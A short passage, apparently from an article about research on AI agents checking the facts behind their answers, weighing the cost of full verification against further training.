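The researchers considered telling agents to verify every fact behind an answer, but this would take a lot of work because each time an agent rejects a candidate, it must also check the replacement. They see further training as a useful complement, even if the model doesn't learn the new fact precisely. For example, a model that has read about an upcoming election may be more likely to check who won.
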